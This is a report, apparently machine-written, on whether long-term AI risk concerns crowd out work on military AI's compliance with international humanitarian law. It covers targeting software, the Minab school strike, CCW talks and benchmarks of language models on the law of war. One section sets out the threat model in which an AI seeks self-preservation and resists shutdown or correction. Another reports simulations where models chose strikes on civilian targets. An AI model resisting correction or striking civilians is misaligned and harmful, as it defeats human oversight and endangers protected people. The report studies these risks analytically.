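# Military AI's Compliance with Humanitarian Law and the Long-Term Risks of Advanced AI: Do the Two Concerns Compete?

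## The two concerns and the terms of the dispute

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for targets, guide drones, sort intelligence and defend computer networks. Lawyers, diplomats and humanitarian organizations ask whether these uses comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules that limit how the parties to a war may fight. A largely separate community of researchers, companies and officials worries that future AI, far more capable than today's, might help someone cause a global catastrophe or escape human control. Some critics say that the fear of future catastrophe draws attention, money and diplomatic effort away from the people whom AI-enabled weapons endanger now. Others answer that work on either concern helps the other, and still others say that the humanitarian focus neglects the larger danger.

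### The rules on attacks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization based in Geneva, promotes international humanitarian law (IHL). According to its 2022 factsheet, IHL protects people who take no part in the fighting, or no longer do, and restricts the weapons and tactics of those who fight. The Charter of the United Nations, not IHL, governs the right to go to war, and allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. An invading army and the army repelling it therefore owe the same care to civilians on the other side.

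Humanitarian law comes from treaties, in particular the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols, and from custom. The ICRC's *War & Law* pages describe custom as general practice that counts as law independently of any treaty. Additional Protocol I, of 1977, contains the rules that matter most for AI in weapons.

The basic rule is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it effectively contributes to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The same bridge can therefore be a lawful target one day and not the next. If there is doubt about whether a person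 is a civilian, Article 50 requires the parties to treat that person as one.

Proportionality limits attacks on targets that are themselves lawful. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the attacker may expect civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are those the attacker expects beforehand, so the number of deaths afterwards does not settle whether the attack was proportionate.

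Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give effective warning unless circumstances rule it out. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty can be met only if someone can still notice the problem and intervene.

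The weapon review comes before any attack. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the protocol by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Several of these six states are leading makers of military drones. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions still bind them as customary law. It is less settled whether customary law also requires weapon reviews. In an automatic United Nations transcript from September 2026, Turkey's delegate accepts a paragraph on legal reviews only on the understanding that each state conducts them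 according to its own obligations.

All of these rules call for judgement about context, which is what makes them hard to hand over to software.

### Autonomous weapons and other military AI

"Military AI" covers several different things, including autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. The person who activates such a weapon may know what kind of object it will strike and roughly where, but does not choose the specific object.

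States have argued about the exact boundary for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Since 2017, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has led the work. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft in use at the end of 2025, covers any integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system is still covered if an operator set the target's parameters in advance. The draft also states that IHL's obligations fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

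States spent days debating single words in that description. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted to keep the word "identify", because without it the description might cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the word could make the group's remit too narrow. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal", while most states wanted to delete it. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disputes to the states' interests in how many of their weapons a future agreement would cover.

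EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and its subtitle asks whether this was "Consensus Without Agreement". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair stated before the adoption that the characterization depends on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. The chair also distinguished between personnel choosing a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation of vehicles, and giving the system a class of targets and leaving it to determine which objects to hit. Only the second case plainly falls within the characterization.

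A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous by this test, because a person, however distant, watches its video feed, chooses the target and fires. But since the test is capability, the same aircraft would seem to become autonomous once it carries software that can find and strike a target unaided, even if its pilots seldom switch that software on.

An AI decision-support system processes large amounts of data and proposes or ranks targets or courses of action for a human who formally decides. The CCW characterization does not cover such systems, because a human stands between the proposal and the strike. IHL does cover them, since ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI states that the law applies to all means and methods of warfare, including AI. The ICRC worries that these systems are unreliable and, in particular, that people rely on them too much. An officer who approves every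 suggestion within seconds formally makes each decision but may exercise little judgment.

Companies build general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind commercial chatbots, for many different tasks. A military can use one to translate intercepted messages or draft a supply plan, and it can put the same model inside a decision-support system. The model is not a weapon, and which rules matter depends on how the military uses it. The most capable of these models are called frontier AI, and long-term worries are mainly about their successors. Both concerns can therefore apply to the same product.

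### Advanced AI and existential risk

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, or comes close to doing so. Two narrower terms are common in the literature. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as humans do, and superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognition.

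An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for instance through an irreversible collapse of civilization. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, such as nuclear war, whether or not humanity recovers. Swoboda and colleagues find that "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" are used as synonyms both by people who sound the alarm about AI, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and by people who want less alarm. They propose reserving "existential" for extinction, because the AI debate is mostly about that. The wider definition above is more common in philosophy and suits this report better, because a dispute about priorities should count every outcome that people concerned about AI's long-term risks have in mind.

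People who fear such outcomes usually have one of two routes in mind. The first, which does not require AGI, is accident or misuse, above all with weapons of mass destruction. AI could give small groups expert knowledge about dangerous pathogens that they now lack, and could help design new agents. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues used an AI system made to find medicines to look for harmful compounds instead. It generated thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than known ones.

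The other route is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want a system to do, and a slightly wrong specification can have perverse results.
2. Whatever its final goal, a capable system will tend to seek certain means to it, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping its goal unchanged.
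3. A system that can improve its own intelligence may do so repeatedly, and pull far ahead of humans in a short time.
4. When people notice that the system is doing the wrong thing and try to switch it off or change its goal, it will resist, because of step 2.
5. If it has by then become superintelligent, it will anticipate their attempts, and they will not regain control.

One can doubt the rapid self-improvement in step 3 and still worry about systems that resist correction. But without step 3 or some other way of reaching superintelligence, one can no longer be confident of the claim in step 5 that nobody could ever put things right.

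### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

The usual shorthand is that humanitarian lawyers deal with near-term problems and people who fear advanced AI deal with long-term ones. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) collected the definitions in circulation and showed how much confusion this shorthand causes, since the definitions differ even in what they measure. Miles Brundage, for example, had called an issue near-term if society is grappling with it today, and long-term if it arises only or mainly once AI is much more advanced, which defines the first group by date and the second by technology.

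Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the labels "near" and "long" with four scales: capabilities, or how advanced the AI is; impacts, or when it affects society, from immediately to the very far future; certainty, or how well the problem is understood; and extremity, or how large the harm could be. The scales are not fully independent, since looking for the largest harms means accepting more speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat capabilities and impacts as two possible meanings of "near" and "long", and certainty and extremity as motives for choosing one subject over another.

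Treating these as the same thing produces arguments that don't address the claim they dispute. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence, and cited a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book had made the case for the threat, nowhere relied on such AI being imminent. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to achieve anything. Much of the dispute over military AI follows the same pattern, with people responding to a claim about the size of a harm by saying that it is decades away.

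The two labels also hide some kinds of problem. Prunkl and Whittlestone were most concerned about the lasting effects of AI that already exists, which fit neither camp. Their examples are civilian, such as inequality that present algorithms might entrench permanently. A military example would be armies becoming used to letting software choose human targets, a habit that could outlast every weapon now in service. The paper's literature survey lists autonomous weapons among the near-term issues, and the effects of transformative AI on international security and on races between rivals among the long-term ones. An arms race in autonomous weapons appears to belong on both lists.

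People who agree on priorities may do so for different reasons. Someone may concentrate on present harms because they believe that we owe more to people alive today, that the worst-off come first, or that advanced AI is too uncertain to work on usefully. The AI scientist Andrew Ng held the last of these views in 2015, when he compared worry about advanced AI to worry about "overpopulation on Mars". News of rapid progress in AI should lead someone who reasons like Ng to reconsider, but it gives no reason to do so to someone whose priority rests on what we owe people alive today.

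The four dimensions omit one difference that matters to this dispute, which is whether there is law to apply. IHL already covers every weapon, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future", in the words of the GGE on LAWS draft. No treaty of similar reach governs the loss of control over advanced AI. The closest rules that Bruun and colleagues describe are regional ones, the European Union's AI Act and a voluntary code that explains what the act expects of developers, including on loss of control. Campaigners on IHL therefore mostly want states to obey, clarify or extend existing rules, while those who fear advanced AI must first get rules written.

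### One system on both sides of the line

Suppose an army trains software to spot mobile missile launchers in satellite and radar data. The software proposes launchers as targets, and an officer approves the strikes. The country's early-warning centre, which tells political leaders whether a nuclear attack is coming, uses the same detections to track the enemy's launchers. One night the software labels a civilian convoy as launchers on the move because its training data did not include that kind of lorry.

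At the targeting desk, this is a standard problem of humanitarian law. If the officer approves the strike, civilians die, and the questions are whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target and whether the weapon's reviewers should have caught the flaw. In the warning centre, the same labels suggest that an enemy is dispersing its nuclear forces before an attack, and leaders may have minutes to decide whether to fire first. Humanitarian law's rules on attacks apply to this second case only at the end, when somebody considers ordering a launch.

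The two uses require the same capabilities, since one unremarkable model serves both. The harm would also begin at about the same time in each case, although the effects of a nuclear war would last for generations. The uses differ in how certain and how extreme the harm is. Misidentifying vehicles is a familiar error with a limited number of victims, whereas a nuclear war started by a false detection has no precedent and could kill many millions. Calling the system "near-term" would assign it to the humanitarian lawyers, but anyone who gives priority to extreme harms has at least as much reason to care about it, because it could cause a catastrophe by accident without any advanced AI.

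Governments already discuss the two dangers together. In June 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, published a first report on AI in the military domain, based on submissions from states and others. According to Bruun and colleagues, the submissions named loss of human control over the use of force, miscalculation and unintended escalation. Guterres addressed both nuclear weapons and compliance with international law in his conclusions, and urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

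### What the two concerns are said to compete for

The distraction argument, as Swoboda and colleagues state it, is that focusing on hypothetical future catastrophes diverts attention and resources from the real and immediate harms of current AI. Its usual examples of present harm are misinformation, privacy violations and biased algorithms, so applying it to the laws of war needs separate support. Prunkl and Whittlestone found hostility on both sides. The near-term camp called long-term fears overblown and a distraction, and some in the long-term camp replied that their problems dwarf any near-term concern. Both complaints assume that the two causes compete for the same attention and resources, so that whatever one gains, the other loses. People who think the concerns support each other reject this assumption, at least in part. For example, a method for testing whether a model stays reliable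 in unfamiliar conditions is useful both to a weapons lawyer and to someone who fears loss of control over AI.

The stock in question has three parts. The most visible is public attention, which includes news coverage, parliamentary hearings, and the few AI topics a minister can keep in mind.

Money and skilled people go together, because grants and salaries largely decide what researchers work on. Some of the money comes from philanthropic funders, who all choose among causes. One is Lex International, a foundation that funds policy work, which The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes on the Geneva talks. Skilled people may be scarcer than money. An engineer who can find the hidden failures of a large model can examine a targeting system or a frontier model, but not both at the same time.

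Diplomatic time is the easiest of the three to count. The CCW's expert group met for a total of ten days in 2025. That February, governments also gathered in Paris for the AI Action Summit, whose organizers had widened the agenda beyond the risks of frontier AI. Bruun and colleagues report that those who had come for commitments on advanced AI were disappointed, while long-standing critics of that focus welcomed the room for concerns such as bias and energy use. The risks of advanced AI were competing directly for space on the agenda, but with civilian issues rather than the laws of war.

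The CCW talks reached their deadline in November 2026. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia, and more time for talks would not have removed that opposition.

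## What humanitarian law demands of military AI

The rules on attacks in Additional Protocol I date from 1977 and do not mention software. Applying them to a system that sorts people and buildings by probability takes a lot of work. According to the distraction argument, this work gets too little money and attention.

### Distinction when targets are rare

A classifier is a program that assigns what it examines to a category, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a cut-off. Its categories match the legal ones fairly well for tanks in an open desert, but often don't for people. An attacker may target members of the enemy's armed forces and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, but not someone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Sensors can't detect legal status, so the classifier has to rely on signs that tend to go with it, such as a rifle or a pattern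 of phone calls. But a shepherd may also carry a rifle, and a fighter's brother may call the same numbers.

Even a classifier that uses these signs well can produce a list with a high share of civilians if fighters are rare. In a hypothetical example, an army screens 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. The system correctly flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians.

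| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Civilians | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |

The army now has a list of 27,800 people, and about 35% of them are civilians. Civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1, so even 1% of the civilians is a large group. The makers could truthfully call the system 98.8% accurate, since it classifies 988,200 of the million people correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate.

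In a place where one adult in five was a fighter, the same software would flag 180,000 fighters and 8,000 civilians, so only about 4% of the list would be wrong. A commander therefore cannot assume that a list will be as reliable in a city as it was near the front. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, also considers cities the hardest setting for autonomous weapons and demilitarized zones the easiest.

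The rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt sets no percentage, but a one-in-three chance that someone is a civilian is surely doubt. Analysts can use such a list to decide whom to investigate, but they then need new information from another source. If a second, fully independent check had the same error rates, both checks would flag 16,200 fighters and only 98 civilians, so less than 1% of the people still on the list would be civilians. Real checks are rarely that independent, because both may rely on the same informant or the same old map.

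Published accuracy figures for real systems are scarce. The best-known figures are for the Maven Smart System, targeting software that Palantir supplies to the US military. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so the current version may be much better. They also measure object recognition, which is easier than working out whether a person is a fighter.

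### Why proportionality is not a threshold

The proportionality test compares expected civilian harm with military advantage. Software can roughly estimate the harm from the number of people in a building and the reach of the blast, but military advantage has no unit. Destroying a bridge may achieve very little on a quiet day and a great deal on the day enemy tanks are due to cross it, and only someone who knows the campaign plan can tell the difference. The law also sets no fixed ratio between advantage and lives. A limit of ten civilian deaths per strike, for example, would let an army kill ten people to destroy one truck, but would stop it from attacking a launcher about to fire on a crowded town if eleven might die.

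Armed forces nonetheless estimate the civilian deaths to expect from a strike, a figure that military doctrine calls the "non-combatant casualty value". Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, built a simulated version by averaging three past cases for each kind of target, which gave 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Drinkall warns that these values leave out population density, the time of day and whether the attacker gave a warning, all of which a commander must consider. Such a number is useful for flagging decisions that should go to a more senior officer. But Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law, argue in *Testing the Limits* (2026) that once software turns a judgement about context into a threshold, it steers commanders towards the option the machine selects.

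### Precautions and automation bias

Software can make more verification feasible by giving the people who plan an attack information they would otherwise lack. Shoker and Dorsey point out that this can raise the legal standard they must meet, so an army with good data on where civilians are has less excuse for not consulting it.

Software can also produce more targets than people can check. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 proposed targets a day would take 500 hours, or more than sixty analysts working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve them all in under six hours but would verify almost nothing. If an army cannot check every target, the obvious way to comply is to strike fewer, since no rule obliges it to attack as fast as its software can propose targets.

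More time would not solve the whole problem, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. A reviewer who has just approved a hundred correct suggestions will probably check the next one less carefully. In the invented example, reviewers would have to reject more than one name in three to remove every civilian. If they caught half of the errors and never dropped a real fighter, 4,900 civilians would stay on the list and make up about 21% of it. Shoker and Dorsey add that operators may gradually lose the skill to do the task unaided, and that AI companies' tests of their models measure neither automation bias nor this loss of skill.

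The CCW's expert group describes what people should contribute as "context-appropriate human control and judgment". According to Bruun and colleagues, the group's chair introduced the phrase to bridge a disagreement between states that held that humanitarian law requires "meaningful human control" and states that thought the necessary human involvement depends on the circumstances. Most states endorsed the new phrase in 2025, and valued having both nouns because control and judgment serve different purposes. India and Israel had reservations, for example about whether the requirement would apply throughout design, deployment and use.

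The phrase would require different things in different settings. On a warship in an empty stretch of sea, a system that shoots down incoming missiles may need only an officer who decides when to switch it on and can switch it off. An officer who approves attacks on individuals in a city would need to see the evidence behind each proposal, have time to examine it, and be free to reject it without penalty. GIGA notes that a supervisor who can override a very fast system may have control only in principle. However, the phrase comes from the talks on autonomous weapons, and those talks leave out decision-support systems, where automation bias is at least as much of a problem.

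### Reviewing software that changes

The weapon review suits a new artillery shell quite well. Engineers fire a sample, lawyers study the results, and everybody can assume that the other shells will behave the same way for years. But a model retrained every few months is in effect a new product each time, and a small change in the training data can alter its errors in unintended ways.

GIGA distinguishes two kinds of machine learning. In offline learning, developers train the system on a fixed dataset and then stop, so reviewers can examine the finished version. In online learning, the system keeps updating itself during operations and may pick up wrong patterns without its operators noticing. GIGA concludes that online learning makes a review before deployment meaningless, and that states using it cannot show that they comply with Article 36. This goes a little too far, because reviewers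 could approve a weapon on condition that its operators switch learning off in the field, or that each update pass the original tests again before use. Khachatryan makes the more modest and more defensible claim that the more a system adapts, the harder it is to show that every use of force is lawful.

A frozen model can also go wrong because its surroundings change. A model trained on summer images may be used in snow, or the enemy may start to move troops in civilian vans. In the base-rate example, moving the system to another population raised the share of civilians on the list from 4% to 35%, even though what the sensors detect had not changed. A review can therefore approve a system only for a described use, and somebody has to notice afterwards if the real use no longer fits the description.

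Decision-support systems raise a further difficulty. Israel has used two such systems, Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender, which proposes people. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that both could in principle pass a formal Article 36 review. It attributes the problem less to their design than to how the military uses them, because the volume of proposals and the pace of use make compliance harder. A review that examines only the software would miss these effects.

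### Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Nearly everything the public knows about Gospel and Lavender comes from journalists who interviewed Israeli soldiers and intelligence officers. Shoker and Dorsey relay reports that some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. At that speed, five people could approve the whole list in a working week. The Israeli military has maintained that its systems are tools for analysts, who must verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. No public record shows conclusively how long the checks took. Shoker and Dorsey also mention that the war damaged or destroyed over 80% of Gaza's buildings, but this figure covers the whole campaign and doesn't show how much of the destruction resulted from targets that software proposed.

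There is less evidence from Ukraine, and most of it comes from companies. Livingstone quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, who said that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The Ukrainian drone companies in the article considered the risk to civilians too high. GIGA states that autonomous weapons in Ukraine cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. Yet it names two weapons in use there, the American Switchblade and the Iranian Shahed-136, and classes both as having a "human in the loop".

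There are more official statements about the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the US military confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior officials who said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, says Maven was behind almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

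The pace was highest at the start. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Shoker and Dorsey give roughly 1,000 a day as the general rate, but their total of just over 13,000 in 38 days averages about 340 a day.

Accounts differ on how the US military used language models. Shoker and Dorsey write that it used them to identify and prioritize targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's model, Claude, does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to find points of interest for intelligence officers. The descriptions may overlap, since a point of interest can become a target after an officer looks at it.

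The best-documented failure happened on the first day, when missiles hit a primary school in Minab. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported a toll of at least 165 civilians. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission later counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

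Officials at first blamed people for the error and told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains how it could have happened without new technology. The school had once been part of a military site. Satellite images showed that it had since gained walls and its own entrance, but reviewers with old information had little reason to check them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school.

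In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays the review's findings that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The official account remains incomplete. Egypt Independent cites members of Congress who say that the investigator submitted a first version in April and that US Central Command has held on to it since. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that by September the command had tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, but the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

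Article 57 requires the people responsible for an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. They can fail in that duty by trusting a stale database as easily as by trusting a machine's recommendation, so it hardly matters under Article 57 whether a human or the AI was to blame, though much of the coverage focuses on that question.

An older case shows that a correct detection can still lead to an attack on people who may have been civilians. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that the strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017,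 and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. But the number of strikes Maven assisted is classified, so the analysis cannot separate the software's effect from other changes in the campaign.

### Tests of language models on the law of war

As language models enter military planning, researchers have begun to test how they handle humanitarian law. For *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 prompts based on the 161 rules in the ICRC's study of customary law. Each prompt openly asks for help with a violation, such as disguising combatants as civilians. The researchers gave each one once to eight models from late 2024 and early 2025, without follow-up questions, and had three other language models vote on whether each answer was a refusal.

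All eight models refused most of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every one, and Mistral Large refused the fewest, 88.8%, answering about 36 of the 322. The models differed much more in how often they explained their refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini gave a reason for 7.8% of the prompts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 80.1%. When the researchers added a standing instruction that described the law, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of explained refusals rose from 24.5% to 98.4%, but o3-mini's rose only to 32.3%. The models were more likely to answer prompts that used technical language or asked for code.

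These results are encouraging, but they cover only blatantly illegal requests, and a staff officer is unlikely to word a request so openly. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes the refusals as fragile, with no guarantee that they would hold in longer exchanges or when a model acts with more autonomy.

Drinkall tested something closer to that. In each of 90 simulated crises, a single model played six countries over 14 turns and picked actions from a menu of 30. The menu included strikes on military sites and dual-use sites such as power stations, as well as on a refugee camp and a hospital. Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in 66.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7%. Nobody had asked the models to break the law. They also tolerated more harm as a crisis went on. The average casualty value of their civilian and dual-use strikes rose from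 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. All three models are old by now, and a menu that offers a refugee camp as a target may suggest that striking it is acceptable. With only 30 runs per model, the number of civilian strikes differed clearly only between Llama and Gemini.

Newer models do better but are still not reliable. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 tactical scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law 92.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5%, even though GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often (18.4% against 8.1%). Across all the models, disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and strikes on protected sites for 27%. The strongest models mostly avoided gross errors but made mistakes about proportionality when several military aims competed, and a threshold would help least in those cases.

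A model can fail by refusing to answer. A legal adviser who asks whether troops may return fire from a hospital needs a correct answer, and a model that declines to discuss hospitals can't help anyone obey the law. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) therefore scores accuracy as well as refusals, on 519 prompts drawn from the US military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulation. All of these tests examine the model alone. Shoker and Dorsey argue that tests should cover the whole arrangement of model, data, interface, operators and tempo, because a model that does well on a static benchmark may behave very differently when people have only seconds to act on its output.

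### Whether existing law is enough

Dear and Pacholska argue in *The Misguided Effort to Regulate Military AI* that existing law is neutral about technology, that humans remain accountable when they delegate force to machines, and that states need neither new rules nor guiding principles for today's narrow AI. They would rather the UN discuss artificial general intelligence and the law on going to war.

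States already agree on much of this. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* reports that the CCW's parties endorsed eleven principles in 2019. These affirm that existing law must guide the use of such weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions on their use.

The ICRC nevertheless wants a treaty. Its October 2025 position, summarized in the ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that carry an unacceptable risk of violating humanitarian law, including unpredictable ones, and for strict limits on the rest. According to Bruun and colleagues, 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate an instrument, without specifying whether it should be binding. Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, agrees that the present rules are inadequate because they assume weapons are under human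 control. But Chang does not expect the great powers to accept a comprehensive treaty, and proposes a few targeted bans, above all on autonomous control of nuclear weapons, along with voluntary technical standards.

The two sides partly mean different things by "enough". Dear and Pacholska are right that using software in an attack does not exempt it from the law. A state that wants new rules can accept this and still think the old ones are too vague to change what engineers build. The two sides also disagree about what the law requires. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC told the expert group that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgement, whereas the United States called them useful guidance, not a legal requirement. If the United States is right, a state may lawfully field a weapon without them as long as it meets the other rules, and only a new agreement could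 change that.

The retired US general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision in the Minab strike. If he is right, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered it. So for decision-support systems, the case for better enforcement of existing law looks stronger than the case for the treaty that campaigners have sought for a decade.

Some people go further and argue that machines could obey the law better than soldiers do, because machines feel no fear or exhaustion and do not want revenge. Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock, whose work is presented in the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation*, question how useful such comparisons between humans and AI are for judging whether targeting is lawful. The argument holds only if at least two things are true. First, the software must make fewer errors than people would in the same conditions. The old Maven figures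 contradict this, though newer systems might achieve it. Second, commanders must use the accuracy to spare civilians, because an army that halves its errors per strike but triples its strikes will kill 50% more civilians. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official whom O'Connor quotes, says that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible.

Software can help with some precautions. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. Such a check might well have flagged the school in Minab. The Pentagon says that two new tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that nobody has independently verified this, and that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate.

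### What compliance consumes

With or without a new treaty, an army that wants its AI to comply with humanitarian law needs the following:

- **Test data.** The data have to come from places like the one where the system will operate, with reliable labels for who was a civilian. Rare errors need large samples: to be 95% confident that a system wrongly flags fewer than one civilian in 1,000, testers must run it on about 3,000 civilians without a single false alarm. They must do this again when the model or the surroundings change.
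- **Evaluators.** These are people who can test the software together with its operators, at realistic speed and against an opponent who is trying to deceive it. They need to understand both machine learning and military operations.
- **Lawyers.** They review the system before the army buys it and after each significant update, and they advise on individual attacks. The second task grows with the number of targets.
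- **Training.** Operators have to learn where the system fails and practise overruling it, for instance in exercises with deliberate errors among the suggestions.
- **Investigation of civilian harm.** Without it, an army never learns how often its lists are wrong. After its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, the Pentagon hired about 166 people for this and related work, according to Lawfare, though it has since cut much of that staff.

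## The argument that long-term fears crowd out humanitarian law

If the distraction argument is right, fear of future AI leaves armies with fewer evaluators, lawyers and investigators. The people who first made the argument had civilian AI in mind and seldom spelled out the steps in their reasoning.

### From biased algorithms to weapons

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority. Many well-known researchers and executives signed it. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* collects replies from ten academics at British institutions. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, wrote that there is "no existential threat or any evidence for one", and that looking for risks that might never exist distracts from the fundamental problems.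 Although he had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, the problems he listed were inaccurate and racially biased systems in policing, courts, job interviews and airports. Only Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a robotics lecturer, mentioned weapons targeting, and he included it among the misuses he thought the signatories were warning about.

A few weeks later, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." In Swoboda and colleagues' summary, the editorial argued that talk of an all-powerful AI drives nations to compete for it, and that the competition produces new military technology that makes catastrophic conflict more likely. This differs from the complaint about distraction, because if fear of powerful AI makes governments want it, weapon reviewers will have more systems to review even if their budget isn't cut. Swoboda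 and colleagues found no evidence that the fear caused the rise in AI investment, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. The drone war in Ukraine also gave armies an obvious reason to buy AI.

Machine-learning researchers have applied the argument to military AI. Simmons-Edler (2024) observed that academics had worried mainly about cybersecurity, biological weapons, disinformation, fraud and "hypothetical rogue artificial general intelligence", and had paid little attention to the AI that armed forces had already begun to deploy. Because fraud and disinformation are present harms, the list suggests that academics who worried about AI neglected its military uses whether they were thinking of the present or the future.

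### The argument in four premises

Applied to the laws of war, the argument runs as follows:

1. Attention, money and diplomatic time are limited.
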